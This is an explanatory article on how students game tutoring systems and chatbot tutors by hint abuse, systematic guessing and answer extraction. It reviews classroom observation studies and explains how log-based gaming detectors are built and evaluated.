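# How learners game tutoring systems and AI assistants, and what gaming detectors teach

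## Hints, mastery and what counts as gaming

In research on educational software, gaming the system means trying to succeed by exploiting the software's properties instead of learning the material. A pupil who clicks through hint after hint until the software shows the answer is gaming, and so is one who types 1, 2, 3, 4 until the software accepts a number. Most of the research concerns tutoring systems, which set problems, check each step of the learner's work, give hints on request and control when the learner moves on. Chatbots now do part of the same job, and learners can get answers from them too.

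Much of the evidence comes from the Cognitive Tutors, a family of tutoring systems that began at Carnegie Mellon University. MATHia, Carnegie Learning's commercial mathematics program, is descended from them. *Targeting Design-Loop Adaptivity* (Fancsali, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that MATHia has hundreds of thousands of users a year, mostly in middle and high schools. In one MATHia exercise, the learner has to solve 65 = 10(x + 6).

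### One problem, step by step

In MATHia, the learner solves this equation by picking moves from menus. A simpler version works the same way but has blanks to fill in. The learner first multiplies out the bracket and completes the line 65 = 10x + __ with 60. Subtracting 60 from both sides leaves 5 = 10x, and dividing by 10 gives x = 0.5. Each line is a step, and the tutor checks it as soon as the learner enters it.

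Suppose the learner forgets to multiply the second term and types 6 in the first blank. The tutor rejects it at once, but it has specific messages only for some errors. *Carnegie Learning MATHia 2019-2020 DataShop Documentation* (Fancsali, 2021), a guide to the system's logs, gives the example of a number that appears in the problem but is the wrong answer, which fits the 6.

The learner can also ask for hints, which usually come in three levels. The first restates the goal of the step (write the right-hand side without brackets). The second explains how to do it without giving the result (multiply both terms in the bracket by 10). The third, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer (enter 60), so the learner only has to type it.

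For each skill, such as multiplying out a bracket, the tutor keeps a mastery estimate, which is the probability that the learner knows the skill. It usually updates the estimate only on the learner's first attempt at a step. A bar on the screen shows the learner's progress on each skill; Carnegie Learning now calls this display the Progress Meter. Once the estimate for every skill in a topic has passed 0.95, MATHia moves the learner to the next topic.

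The 0.95 mastery threshold is a convention, and other systems have used 0.8 or 0.9. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) found that learners who finished a lesson at 0.98 or above were more accurate in the next lesson than those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. This is only weak evidence that students would learn more under a stricter threshold, because it is a correlation from a system that did not yet require learners to reach mastery before moving on.

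A learner can also leave a topic without mastering it, because MATHia sets a maximum number of problems, often 25, and moves on any learner who reaches it. Ritter and Fancsali reported in *MATHia X* (2016) that students left about 12% of sections this way. The software flags these cases to the teacher, who is supposed to try another way of explaining the material. The logs list learners who mastered everything as "graduated" and those who reached the maximum as "promoted".

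### The same step, gamed

Here are three invented logs of the first step. In each of them the step appears on the screen at 10:02:00.

| Learner | What the log records |
|---|---|
| Works on the step | 10:02:21 enters 6, rejected with a message about the error; 10:02:48 enters 60, accepted |
| Abuses hints | 10:02:01 first hint; 10:02:02 second hint; 10:02:03 bottom-out hint; 10:02:06 enters 60, accepted |
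| Guesses systematically | 10:02:02 enters 10; 10:02:04 enters 20; 10:02:05 enters 30; 10:02:07 enters 40; 10:02:08 enters 50; 10:02:10 enters 60, accepted |

Hint abuse means clicking quickly through the hints to reach the answer without reading or thinking. The second learner spent about a second on each of the first two hints, too little time to read them. Systematic guessing means entering answers in quick succession until the system accepts one. The third learner has noticed, or just guessed, that the answer is a multiple of ten.

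All three learners end up with 60 in the blank and reach the next step. When Fancsali and colleagues prepared MATHia's logs for their statistical models, they kept only the first action on each step and counted both errors and hint requests as incorrect. In that format, the three learners have identical records, each with one incorrect first action. A researcher needs the later actions and timing data to tell them apart.

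In theory, gaming should not get students through a topic, because credit for a skill comes from right answers on the first try. Baker, Corbett and colleagues explained in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004) why this safeguard could fail. The tutor eventually ran out of new problems and repeated old ones, and teachers moved slow students ahead so that they would not fall too far behind the class. A patient student could therefore advance without learning. A student who only wants to get past the current problem can also do so immediately by gaming, whatever happens to the mastery estimate.

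### Where the name came from

The behaviour is much older than the name. In *Gaming the System*, a 2011 look back at the field, Ryan Baker, who led the 2004 study, credits the first report to Tait, Hartley and Anderson. They described the behaviour in 1973 among students taught by teletype, a typewriter-like terminal connected to a computer. According to *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), some of those students picked the correct answer out of the feedback, skipped the rest and moved on.

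Early Cognitive Tutors gave the answer on demand. According to Baker and colleagues, designers replaced this feature with hints in several levels partly because students overused it. So the hint sequence that students later learned to click through was partly a response to gaming.

For years researchers had names mostly for particular tricks, such as "hint abuse", which Aleven and Koedinger wrote about in 2000. Some people called the whole phenomenon "sleazing", a term coined by a high-school student, but it was too rude for most publications. Baker held a contest to find a better term, and Desney Tan won with "gaming the system". Two papers introduced it in 2004. The term let researchers treat hint abuse and systematic guessing as forms of one behaviour, which might also occur in other kinds of learning software.

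The first definition of gaming was getting correct answers and advancing through the curriculum by systematically exploiting regularities in the tutor's feedback and help. By 2011 Baker had widened it to any educational task in which someone tries to succeed that way "rather than by thinking through the material". Both definitions include the learner's aim, which has to be inferred because the log records only actions.

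### Off-task behaviour, cheating and struggle

One of the two founding papers has "off-task behavior" in its title. Baker wrote in 2011 that he had regretted this ever since, and that his group stopped treating gaming as a type of off-task behaviour after that one paper. By then, Walonoski and Heffernan (2006) had also used the label in their title, *Detection and Analysis of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*.

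The regret makes sense, because a student who is gaming is actively using the software, unlike one who chats about the weekend or reads a magazine. Even in 2004, the classroom observers recorded gaming as a separate category, and they conceded in a footnote to their paper that gaming is on-task if "on-task" means looking at the screen. Any measure based on visible activity will count gaming as work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, also distinguish gaming from aimless play inside the software, such as typing nonsense or drawing shapes with a graphing tool, which isn't aimed at getting the answer.

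Gaming also differs from cheating in that it exploits a loophole without breaking a rule. Baker and colleagues draw a comparison with the SAT, the American college admission test. Preparation companies openly teach students to exploit the way its questions are built, and people generally accept this but not copying answers. Similarly, a student who presses a tutoring system's hint button three times in three seconds wastes a chance to learn but breaks no rule, because the button is there for students to use.

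Gaming is harder to tell apart from honest struggle than from cheating or off-task behaviour. An observer who knows the rules can identify cheating, and can spot most off-task behaviour by looking around the room. But a struggling student may press the same buttons in the same order as one who is gaming, and the difference lies in what the student is thinking. If the hint abuser in the table had entered 60 at 10:02:31 instead of 10:02:06, the student would still have skipped two hints, but would then have spent 28 seconds with the bottom-out hint on the screen.

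Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, argued that a student who clicks quickly to the last, or bottom-out, hint may have been looking for a worked example, which is a respectable way to learn. They estimated how long each student thought about these hints by adding the time before the student typed the answer, excluding the typing itself, to any extra time spent on the next step, on the assumption that some of that extra time went on thinking back over the hint. Among 18 students using a geometry tutor, those who thought longer tended to learn more (the estimate had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain). The sample is small, but the result counts against any rule that treats every quick trip to the last hint as abuse. LearnLab's *Help abuse* classes clicking through hints as gaming, yet notes that students typically study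 the last hint for some time before they follow it.

Response time alone can't settle the matter either. Shih and colleagues give a made-up example of a student who waits 15 seconds before answering, spending three of those seconds on the hint, two looking at the clock and nine thinking about a date. They used each student's median time so that a few long daydreams would not distort the estimate, but the log doesn't show how a student spent the time on any single step.

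EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015) describes one remedy, an algorithm that uses the student's skill level, time spent on the problem and recent actions to classify a help request as needed or abusive. This seems right in principle, since a student who cannot do the step ought to ask. But the skill level is an estimate from the logs, and Liu and colleagues point out that gaming contaminates the data behind such estimates.

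Students who game may still be thinking about the material. Zhang and colleagues asked ten students to think aloud while they worked through chemistry problems, and the students said more while gaming than at other times. They read hints aloud and noticed errors, but they planned less. The study is tiny, and people talk differently with a researcher beside them, but it fits the description of gaming as "self-regulated non-learning", a choice about how to spend effort.

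In the 2004 study, the most frequent gamers all started with little knowledge of the topic, but many students who started equally low never gamed, and earlier research had found that such students often use help well. A tutor that treats every fast hint request as abuse would hinder them. Even a previously validated detector can be wrong. In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* (2022), Huang, Dang and colleagues applied one to experiments with an algebra tutor. They found no association between the gaming it detected and learning, which made them doubt that it was measuring gaming.

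### When help comes as conversation

A chatbot tutor is usually a general language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, sometimes given written instructions about the course. *How Do I ...?* (2026) analyses students' conversations with two of these chatbots. Engineering students at a British university used one whose instructions contained their tasks and each student's progress on them. Students in a computer science course at an American university used one that had no access to specific course materials and worked much like ChatGPT.

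A student working on 65 = 10(x + 6) can ask such a chatbot why the 6 is also multiplied by 10, paste in the equation and ask for x, or ask whether 60 is right. The model writes a new reply each time, so there is no fixed hint sequence to click through, and the answer may appear in the first reply, within an explanation the student sincerely wanted. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) cites earlier research on tutoring dialogues for the point that a reply can solve the problem and still be poor tutoring because it reveals too much.

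Answer extraction is when a student uses a chatbot to get the solution rather than an explanation or a hint. Answer leakage is when a chatbot tutor reveals a solution it was meant to withhold. Either can happen without the other. A tutor may leak an answer to a student who never asked for it, and a chatbot that was never instructed to withhold anything isn't leaking when it gives the solution to a student who asks.

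Speed is also weaker evidence of gaming than it is in MATHia, since one typed sentence can replace all three hint clicks. This may not even be a loophole, because teachers in the American course encouraged students to use the chatbot freely, without penalty, on assignments that counted towards their grades. The British students could open the solutions whether or not they used the chatbot, so they had less reason to try to get answers from it.

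The two kinds of tutor overlap. Rori, the system used in the 2025 study of mastery thresholds, teaches children in several African countries through a WhatsApp chatbot, but its lessons are fixed sets of ten problems. Carnegie Learning (2025) describes generative AI work that includes an AI tutor meant to give more targeted help.

### Two numbers for judging detectors

A gaming detector is a model or set of rules that labels logged actions or learners as gaming. To build or test one, researchers commonly cut the logs into short stretches of actions, called clips, and have people label each clip. They then have to show that the labelers agree with one another and that the detector's labels match theirs.

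Kappa measures how far the first kind of agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is full agreement. When gaming is rare, two coders can agree on most clips by labeling nearly all of them "not gaming". If chance alone would produce 80% agreement and the coders reach 90%, kappa is only 0.5. The two coders in the think-aloud study reached a kappa of 0.86 on 100 clips of eight actions each.

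AUC, which some papers write as A', is the chance that a detector scores a random gaming case higher than a random non-gaming one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUC measures only how well the detector ranks cases, so a detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms if gaming is rare.

### What the evidence has to answer

If a company or a school judges a system by engagement, such as completed steps, time on the software or skills mastered, how far can those numbers rise while students learn little? Many studies link gaming to low learning, but weak students may both game more and learn less, so the evidence also has to show whether gaming itself reduces learning.

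Another question is which users exploit the help they are given, when they do it, and whether closing a loophole leads them to learn or only to look for the next one. Baker and colleagues warned of an "arms race" in 2004, when students were exploiting hint buttons. Students have more ways to try to exploit a chatbot, because they can argue with it.

The last question is whether monitoring, by software or by a person reading its logs, can distinguish productive activity from activity that only looks productive, and whether it can still do so with new students and new lessons without punishing students who are merely stuck.

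## What classroom observers and early help logs found

A 2000 study by Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger, four years before the classroom study that gave gaming its name, examined how students used help in the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a high school program. The tutor offered hints and a glossary of theorems with a short example for each, but students rarely opened the glossary. When they asked for hints, they went on to the bottom-out hint 82% of the time, according to *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* (Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues). Baker credits the 2000 study with linking help abuse to learning, before the 2004 papers linked gaming as a whole to learning.

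### Clicking through the hints

A student who reads every hint carefully can also reach the last one, so the 82% doesn't prove abuse. LearnLab reports that in a second study of the geometry tutor, published by Aleven and colleagues in 2006, students abused the hints on 36% of their actions. Most of the abuse seems to have been fast clicking. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, a project page by Roll, Aleven and colleagues about a later system, cites the 2006 study as finding that 30% of actions were hint requests in quick succession.

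These percentages depend heavily on how one counts. A student who clicks through a hint sequence makes one decision but leaves several lines in the log. When Aleven's group counted each rapid run of requests as a single action, the 36% fell to 14%, so the runs must have averaged at least three clicks. The lower figure probably better reflects how often students decided to skip the explanations.

Not every student rushed through the hints. In 2006, Roll and colleagues measured how long students using the ordinary geometry tutor looked at a hint before asking for the next one. The average was 8 seconds, enough to read a sentence or two, though an average can combine students who read for 15 seconds with students who click after one second. Some of the fast clickers may have wanted a worked example, as Shih and colleagues argued. Koedinger and colleagues accept this explanation, but only for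 a small number of students.

Aleven's group also wanted to judge everything students did, including when they didn't ask for help, so they wrote a set of if-then rules by hand. Under these rules, a good help seeker takes time to read the problem and the hints, and asks for help when a step is unfamiliar, when it is unclear what to do, or after an error they can't fix. In *Toward Tutoring Help Seeking* (2004), Aleven, McLaren and colleagues applied an early version of the rules to students' actions and classed 72% of the actions as unproductive.

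The first rules classed 72% of students' actions as errors, so they may well have been too strict. They required students always to take their time before attempting a step. Koedinger and colleagues noticed in the logs that quick actions on steps a student already knew how to do went with large learning gains, so they changed the rules to allow such actions. In a later study, Roll and colleagues classed only 17% of actions as errors, and students who made more of these errors improved less from pretest to posttest (a correlation of -0.42). The students and circumstances had also changed, so we can't attribute the drop in errors to the revised rules alone.

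### Help that students did not ask for

The other common problem in the logs was the reverse of hint abuse. In the 2000 study, students who had made several errors in a row on a step without seeing a hint were more likely to try again than to ask for one. Ido Roll, one of the researchers, told Education Week in 2011 that after one error, 25% of students asked for help and 75% tried again, and that the pattern persisted after further errors. Koedinger and colleagues summed up the habit as asking for instant help or none at all.

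The tutor's scoring may encourage some of this behavior. Only the first action on a step affects the mastery estimate, and a hint request counts no better than an error. A student who guesses first might therefore get full credit, and a wrong guess hurts the estimate no more than asking for a hint would. This explains why a student would guess before asking for a hint, but not why the student would keep guessing after the first error, when neither choice affects the estimate.

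Later evidence makes it less clear that these students needed the help they avoided. In *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments* (2014), Roll, Baker and colleagues followed 38 high-school students who used the geometry tutor for two months. They compared whether a student sought or avoided help on each step with how that student did on later steps requiring the same skill. Help abuse was associated with poorer learning at every skill level, which supports the earlier studies. But EdSurge reports that students with little skill on a step, who should have asked for help under the early rules, benefited from trying first and not from asking.

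Comparing each student's steps with one another controls for stable differences between students, such as general ability, but not for differences between steps. A student may ask for help on exactly the steps that are hardest to learn from, which would make help look useless even if it isn't. So the 2014 result is a good reason to doubt that a struggling student who doesn't ask for a hint is making a mistake, but it doesn't prove that hints don't help such students.

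### Two observers in five classrooms

A log of hint requests doesn't show when a student is talking to a neighbour or reading a magazine, so it can't be used to compare gaming with ordinary inattention. Baker and colleagues made that comparison in their 2004 study by watching students in class. They had set out to study off-task behaviour and included gaming as an extra category on the coding sheet. Baker later wrote that adding it took very little effort, and that a study designed to test a single hypothesis would have left it out.

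The students, aged about 12 to 14, came from five middle-school classes at two suburban schools in the north-eastern United States, and 70 of them were present for the whole study. The lesson took two class periods and covered scatterplots. Students chose which variables to plot, scaled and labelled each axis, and plotted the points. The day before, they had watched a narrated slide presentation on these ideas, and they took the pre-test straight afterwards so that any gain in scores would reflect learning from the tutor and not from the slides. The researchers wrote two nearly equivalent exercises and gave each to half the students as the pre-test and to the other half as the post-test. They marked each step separately, so a student who chose the wrong variable could still earn marks for a sensible scale.

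Two of the researchers observed students one at a time, for 20 seconds at a time, in an order fixed before the lesson so that a dramatic event across the room wouldn't attract their attention. They watched out of the corner of the eye while appearing to look at someone else. If a student did two things in the 20 seconds, the observer recorded only the first. Observers recorded gaming only if the student quickly and systematically entered several wrong answers or help requests within that time. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

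| What the student was doing | Share of time | Students seen doing it at least once | Correlation with post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone on the tutor | 78% | 100% | not reported |
| Talking about the subject | 4% | not reported | -0.24 |
| Talking about something else | 11% | 41% | -0.19 |
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | -0.38 |
| Inactive for the full 20 seconds | 3% | 21% | -0.08 |
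| Off-task alone (a magazine, the web) | 1% | 9% | -0.08 |

The 3% figure is a share of time, while the 36% in the geometry logs is a share of actions, and this difference may explain much of the gap. If a log had 36 hint clicks lasting one second each and 64 other actions lasting 15 seconds each, the clicks would make up 36% of the actions but less than 4% of the time. The two studies also differed in lesson, age group and definition.

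Baker's group later found a roughly similar rate when it returned to suburban schools with a scatterplot lesson. Among students using the ordinary version of the tutor, observers saw 33% gaming at least once, according to Koedinger and colleagues, and those students gamed about 17% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives between 5% and 6% of class time spent gaming.

### What a few glances can miss

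The 2004 observers could establish that gaming was uncommon, but not extremely rare, in ordinary lessons. Their evidence about individual students was weaker. If gaming made up 3% of the 563 observations, they recorded it fewer than 20 times. They saw 17 different students gaming, so they must have seen most of them do it only once.

Baker and colleagues compared "high-gaming" students, those who gamed in more than 10% of their observations, with the rest. A student seen gaming once in eight observations (12.5%) would get the label, but one seen gaming once in eleven (9%) would not. A student who gamed a tenth of the time had about a 43% chance of never being seen gaming in eight observations. Some students in the group that "never" gamed probably did, and observers could have missed rarer or slower kinds of gaming altogether. Mistakes like these usually make two groups look more alike than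 they are, so they are not a reason to think that the study exaggerated the difference in learning.

The study did not directly check whether its two observers would have given the same 20 seconds the same label. They watched one practice class together but avoided looking at the same student at the same moment, because the student might have noticed two adults watching. Their records for that class agreed closely on how common each behaviour was overall (a correlation of 0.99) and fairly closely student by student (0.79). But both observers mostly saw students working, and agreement about that would raise both correlations even if they disagreed about which rare moments were gaming. Kappa can't be calculated for single observations in this study, although it can in later work with clips.

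### Gaming and the post-test

The lesson worked for most students, and the average score rose from 40% to 71%. Students who gamed more tended to score lower on the post-test (a correlation of -0.38). This correlation was about as strong as those of the post-test with the pre-test (0.32) and with general academic achievement (0.36). With both of those held constant, it was still -0.34. That figure leaves out one of the five classes, because its teacher had thrown away the sheet that linked students to their code numbers.

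Baker and colleagues presented this as evidence against the time-on-task hypothesis, the old idea in education research that students learn in proportion to the time they spend engaged with the material. Off-task conversation took up nearly four times as much of the lesson as gaming, so under that hypothesis it should have done more damage. Its correlation with the post-test was only -0.19, which was not statistically significant.

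The study is too small, though, to settle whether gaming or off-task talk is worse. With 70 students, the standard 95% intervals for their correlations with scores overlap a good deal, running from about -0.57 to -0.16 for gaming and from about -0.41 to 0.05 for off-task talk. It is safer to conclude that gaming went with lower scores than to conclude that it had a stronger link to them than off-task talk did.

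The correlations in the table may not be causal. Talking to the teacher or a classmate about the subject also went with lower post-test scores, even after the researchers controlled for pre-test and achievement. This is more likely because struggling students talked more, or because teachers went over to them, than because the talk hurt their learning. The same factors could also explain why gaming went with lower scores. Students who gamed more also talked more about the subject (0.37). The researchers suggested that these students might have been collecting answers from people as well as from the software, but added that teachers might have come over because they saw the gaming.

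### Eight students against twenty-four

The 8 high-gaming students averaged 44% on the post-test, while the 53 students whom nobody saw gaming averaged 78%. But the high-gaming students had started at 8% and the others at 49%, so the raw comparison can't rule out that weak students may both game more and learn less.

Baker and colleagues therefore compared the gamers with non-gamers who had started equally low. None of the 8 gamers had scored above 17% on the pre-test, and 24 non-gamers had also scored 17% or less. The two groups' pre-test scores were almost identical, at 8% and 7%. After the lesson, the gamers scored 44% and these non-gamers scored 68%.

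A gap of 24 points between groups that started level is large, and it counts against the idea that gaming is only a symptom of knowing little at the start. But eight students are very few. The p-value was 0.10, so if gaming made no difference, a gap at least this big in either direction would occur about one time in ten. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about 5 points in the gamers' favour to about 53 points against them.

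The other problem is that the students chose for themselves whether to game, which a larger sample would not have solved. The researchers matched them on a single test, but students with the same low score could still differ in what they understood. One student with 8% may be close to understanding scatterplots while another is lost. The groups may also have differed in how much they cared. A student who only wants to finish could game the tutor, learn little in the rest of the lesson and rush the post-test, and would score badly even if the gaming itself did no harm.

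Baker and colleagues proposed two explanations. One was that gaming is a sign that students care more about getting through the problems than about learning, an attitude that reduces what they learn even when they aren't gaming. The other was that students game on exactly the steps they find hardest, and so skip the practice they most need. Stopping the gaming might help learning a lot if the second explanation is right, but might do nothing if the first is. The researchers couldn't tell which was right by watching from across the room, because both would look the same for 20 seconds. They thought they could rule out lack of interest, since high-gaming students were off-task in other ways about as often as non-gamers (15% and 14% of the time).

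Some of the same researchers later became less confident that gaming had a direct effect. After an experiment in which fewer students gamed but the class as a whole did not learn more, Koedinger and colleagues, including Baker, wrote that gaming might not directly cause poor learning.

### In the laboratory they stopped

Studying students in a laboratory could avoid some of these difficulties, but gaming seems to be different there. Baker recalls a colleague who asked why gaming was worth studying at all. When students started to game her tutor in the laboratory, she told them to stop, and they did. In the classrooms that Baker's group observed, students who were told to stop typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

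This is an anecdote, without counts or matched groups, but it is plausible. Laboratory volunteers have little reason to defy the experimenter, while pupils have a whole year of lessons to get through. Baker also describes a case with more evidence. Laboratory studies in the United States had found that students who became bored with a learning program tended to stay bored, but newer studies in American classrooms suggested that students relieved their boredom by going off-task for a while.

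If students stop gaming when an adult is close by, classroom observers may undercount it. Observers watch from the corner of their eye to hide which student they are watching, but students can still see that there is an extra adult in the room. The 3% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

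## How gaming detectors are built

A gaming detector works from the log of students' actions, so it can cover every student in every lesson, while a classroom observer can watch only one student at a time, and only on the days they visit. The log doesn't show which actions were gaming, so researchers first need a person to label some examples. They then need a way to derive a general rule from them.

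### Labels from the classroom and from the log

The first detectors were trained on live classroom observations. Baker's group used the records of its 2004 classroom study. Walonoski and Heffernan observed eight classes that had used ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, throughout the 2004-2005 school year. Their observers, whom the students took for assistant teachers, watched each student from a modest distance for 20 to 30 seconds. They recorded gaming if it occurred at any point in that time, whereas Baker's observers had recorded only the first behavior they saw. Even so, only 19 of the 850 observations (2.2%) were of gaming.

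Two observers also coded the same students at the same moments 71 times, which Baker's observers had avoided doing. They chose the same one of six codes 77% of the time and never disagreed about whether a student was gaming. Their agreement on gaming means little, because at a gaming rate of 2.2%, 71 observations would contain only one or two cases.

Researchers then have to match each live label to the log, and it is hard to know which actions the observer saw. Walonoski and Heffernan tried windows of five lengths around each observation, from 30 seconds to six minutes. The longer windows worked at least as well as the short ones, which they thought was because students who game tend to keep doing it. Longer windows help identify the students who game but are less useful for finding the moments when they do it, because many of the actions in a six-minute window may have nothing to do with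 what the observer saw.

Text replays avoid the matching problem. A program prints each clip of the log as text for a coder to read and label. In 2008, Baker and de Carvalho reported that this was about 40 times faster than classroom observation, because the coder could work through old logs at any time without visiting a school. Detectors trained on these labels also seemed more accurate.

A text replay usually shows when each action happened, the problem, what the student entered, the skill involved and whether the answer was right. The coder can't see the student's face or scrap paper, or hear a neighbour whisper the answer. A classroom observer might notice the whisper but would have trouble seeing what the student had typed over the previous two minutes.

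Checking a detector against text-replay labels is also circular, because the coder and the detector work from the same log. If the log leads both to the same mistake, they will still agree. A detector that matches the labels perfectly has learned to reproduce the coder's judgments, which may be wrong about what the student was thinking.

Clip length also affects how much the coder sees. In one widely used set of labels from Cognitive Tutor Algebra, most clips are five actions long. A clip of that length would include all three hint requests and the one answer from the invented hint abuser in the table of logs, but only five of the systematic guesser's six guesses. A longer clip gives the coder more context, but its single label also covers more ordinary work.

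*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) describes the algebra set, which covers 59 students over a whole school year. An expert labelled 10,397 clips and marked 708 (6.8%) as gaming. Several of the detectors below were trained on these clips, so they also learned any quirks in that expert's judgement.

### Turning a log into features

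A detector uses features computed from the log, which are numbers or yes-or-no facts about an action or a clip. Time is the obvious feature, but three seconds is quick for multiplying out a bracket and slow for copying a number from a hint. Walonoski and Heffernan therefore compared each student's time with the average for all students on the same problems, and called it "extra-quick" if it was more than one standard deviation below that average. With an average of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 8, any time under 12 seconds would qualify.

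Speed is also more informative when combined with other facts. *Using response times to model student disengagement*, a paper by Beck from the same period, estimated the probability that a student was trying to answer a question from three inputs: response time, question difficulty and whether the answer was right. A fast right answer to an easy question probably reflects competence, while a fast wrong answer to a hard one looks more like a guess. Beck checked the model on data from 231 students.

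Other features record what the student did earlier. Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* (2005), used 26 base features. Some describe the action itself, such as how long it took and whether the student was typing in a box or choosing from a menu. Others describe the student's history, such as how many errors the student had made on the same skill in past problems. In a scatterplot lesson, the features most closely tied to harmful gaming included several quick actions in a row and a high rate of errors on menu questions. In a geometry lesson, they included a run of very brief help requests and repeated help requests on skills that the student usually got wrong.

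A detector also needs an estimate of what the student already knows, because a student who has mastered a skill can work fast without gaming. Detectors in Cognitive Tutors can use the tutor's mastery estimate. ASSISTments had nothing like it at the time, so Walonoski and Heffernan used the share of earlier problems the student had got right, which they called "poor man's prior knowledge". Gaming distorts both measures, since a student who guesses on familiar steps gets a low estimate.

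Researchers usually let features combine, so that a streak of quick actions can count for more when the student has a record of errors. Adding the squares and all the pairs turns the 26 base features into 377 candidate features. Walonoski and Heffernan started with 52 basic measures and ended up with 1,430 candidates to explain 19 cases of gaming. With so many candidates and so few cases, some will match the labels by luck.

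### The first machine-learned detector

Baker's group published its first detector in 2004 and revised it in 2005. Observers had recorded roughly how often each student gamed, but nobody had labelled the individual actions in the log, a problem that text replays later solved. The researchers therefore used a latent response model, in which the quantity of interest (here, whether each action was gaming) is hidden and only a total that depends on it is known.

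The model first gives every action m a score, which is a weighted sum of the selected features x:

score(m) = α₀ + α₁x₁(m) + α₂x₂(m) + … + αₖxₖ(m)

If the score is above a cutoff, the action counts as gaming, so g(m) = 1. Otherwise g(m) = 0. The model then works out the share of a student's n actions that count as gaming:

Ĝ = [g(1) + g(2) + … + g(n)] / n

Researchers fit the model by choosing features and their weights α to bring Ĝ close to the share of time observers saw each student gaming.

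As an invented example, suppose an action's score is 0.1q + 0.05qe, where q is the number of quick actions in a row and e is the number of past errors on the skill, with a cutoff of 0.5. A student with four quick actions and no past errors scores 0.4, so the latest action doesn't count as gaming. With three past errors, the score would be 1.0, and the action would count. If 20 of a student's 200 actions count as gaming, Ĝ is 10%. An observer who saw that student gaming in one of eight glances would have recorded 12.5%, which is a good fit for this student.

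The example also shows two limits of the method. First, with about eight observations per student, the targets are crude, so a student whose true rate is 5% will usually appear as 0% or 12.5%. Second, any other 20 of the 200 actions would have given the same Ĝ, so the model can be right about which students game but wrong about when. This hardly matters for an end-of-week report to the teacher, but a tutor meant to step in at the right moment needs more accurate timing.

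### Harmful and harmless gaming

Some of the students observers saw gaming learned little, while others did well anyway. Baker and colleagues called the first group "GAMED-HURT" and the second "GAMED-NOT-HURT". They separated these groups because they wanted the tutor to respond to gaming, and interrupting students who are learning well has no benefit. They also thought the groups gamed in different ways. If so, a detector might be able to use the log to tell them apart.

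The 2004 version treated students whose gaming was harmful and those whose gaming was not alike during training. The researchers trained the 2005 version to find only the first group, which made it much better at telling the two apart. They also improved the search for features and added two features that identify skills on which the tutor made little difference, because most students either already had them or never learned them.

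In the lesson and classes it was trained on, the revised detector distinguished harmful gamers from students never seen gaming with an A' (also called AUC) of 0.85, and from harmless gamers with an A' of 0.96.

The detector separates harmless gamers from other gamers better than it separates gamers from everyone else, because it was trained to give harmless gamers low scores and evidently did. It would be a poor choice for someone who wanted to count all gaming.

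The 0.96 also comes from very few students. The observers had seen only 17 students gaming, who can form at most 72 pairs of one harmful and one harmless gamer. Ranking five more of those pairs wrongly would have lowered the figure by about 0.07.

The "hurt" label also means that lower learning among the students this detector flags isn't new evidence that gaming reduces learning, because poor learning is part of the definition of a harmful gamer.

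### A decision tree for ASSISTments

Walonoski and Heffernan tried 12 learning algorithms, and none did significantly better than the others. They chose a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of simple questions about the features, mainly because people can read it. They also liked that its rules agreed with earlier findings, such as the link between gaming and both low prior knowledge and difficult problems. That is a sensible reason to choose a model, but because they chose the tree partly for this agreement, it adds little independent support for those findings.

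The tree was right about 96% of the time, but gaming was so rare that always answering "not gaming" would have been right nearly 98% of the time. The tree correctly classified about 98% of the observations without gaming but caught only about 19% of the gaming, which works out to roughly four true alarms and 17 false ones in 850 observations. Walonoski and Heffernan admitted that the accuracy was not fully satisfactory, but still thought the tree could be used in ASSISTments as it was. With four out of five alarms false, that seems too generous, at least for any response that a student would notice.

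Another part of the study used a simple hand-written rule. If a student asked for a hint or gave a wrong answer three times in a row on any step, the rule counted the whole problem as gamed and added one to a running index. A problem without any such run subtracted one. Further gamed problems added to the student's gaming score only when the index was above three, so a student could have a few bad problems without being treated as a gamer. The rule ignores time, though, and would treat a student who is stuck on several problems in a row the same as one who is guessing.

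### Thirteen patterns from an expert

Instead of fitting weights, researchers can find out how an expert recognizes gaming and write that down. Luc Paquette, Adriana de Carvalho and Ryan Baker did this in 2014 with the algebra clips. An expert thought aloud while working through clips, and the researchers turned the remarks into yes-or-no features. One feature marks a student clicking towards the bottom-out hint, another marks an answer similar to the one before, and a third marks a student trying the same answer in a different part of the problem. With the expert's help, the researchers combined these features into 13 patterns of action. A clip that contains any of these patterns counts as gaming.

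In one of the patterns, the student requests help while searching for the bottom-out hint, enters a wrong answer, and then enters a similar wrong answer. The invented clip below shows five actions from the step 65 = 10x + __, where the right answer is 60.

| Action | Time | What the log records | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:21 | enters 6, rejected | incorrect |
| 2 | 10:02:23 | first hint | help |
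| 3 | 10:02:24 | second hint | help, searching for bottom-out hint |
| 4 | 10:02:27 | enters 50, rejected | incorrect |
| 5 | 10:02:29 | enters 70, rejected | incorrect, similar answer |

A program compares the pattern with each run of three consecutive actions in the clip. Actions 1 to 3 don't match because action 1 is not a help request. Actions 2 to 4 don't match because action 3 is a hint request where the pattern requires a wrong answer. Actions 3 to 5 match every part of the pattern, so the clip counts as gaming.

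If the student had read the second hint for half a minute before entering 50, action 3 would no longer look like a search for the last hint, and this pattern wouldn't match. The same two wrong answers would look like errors made while trying to use the hint. The features contain most of the expert's judgement, and the patterns mainly record which combinations the expert found suspicious.

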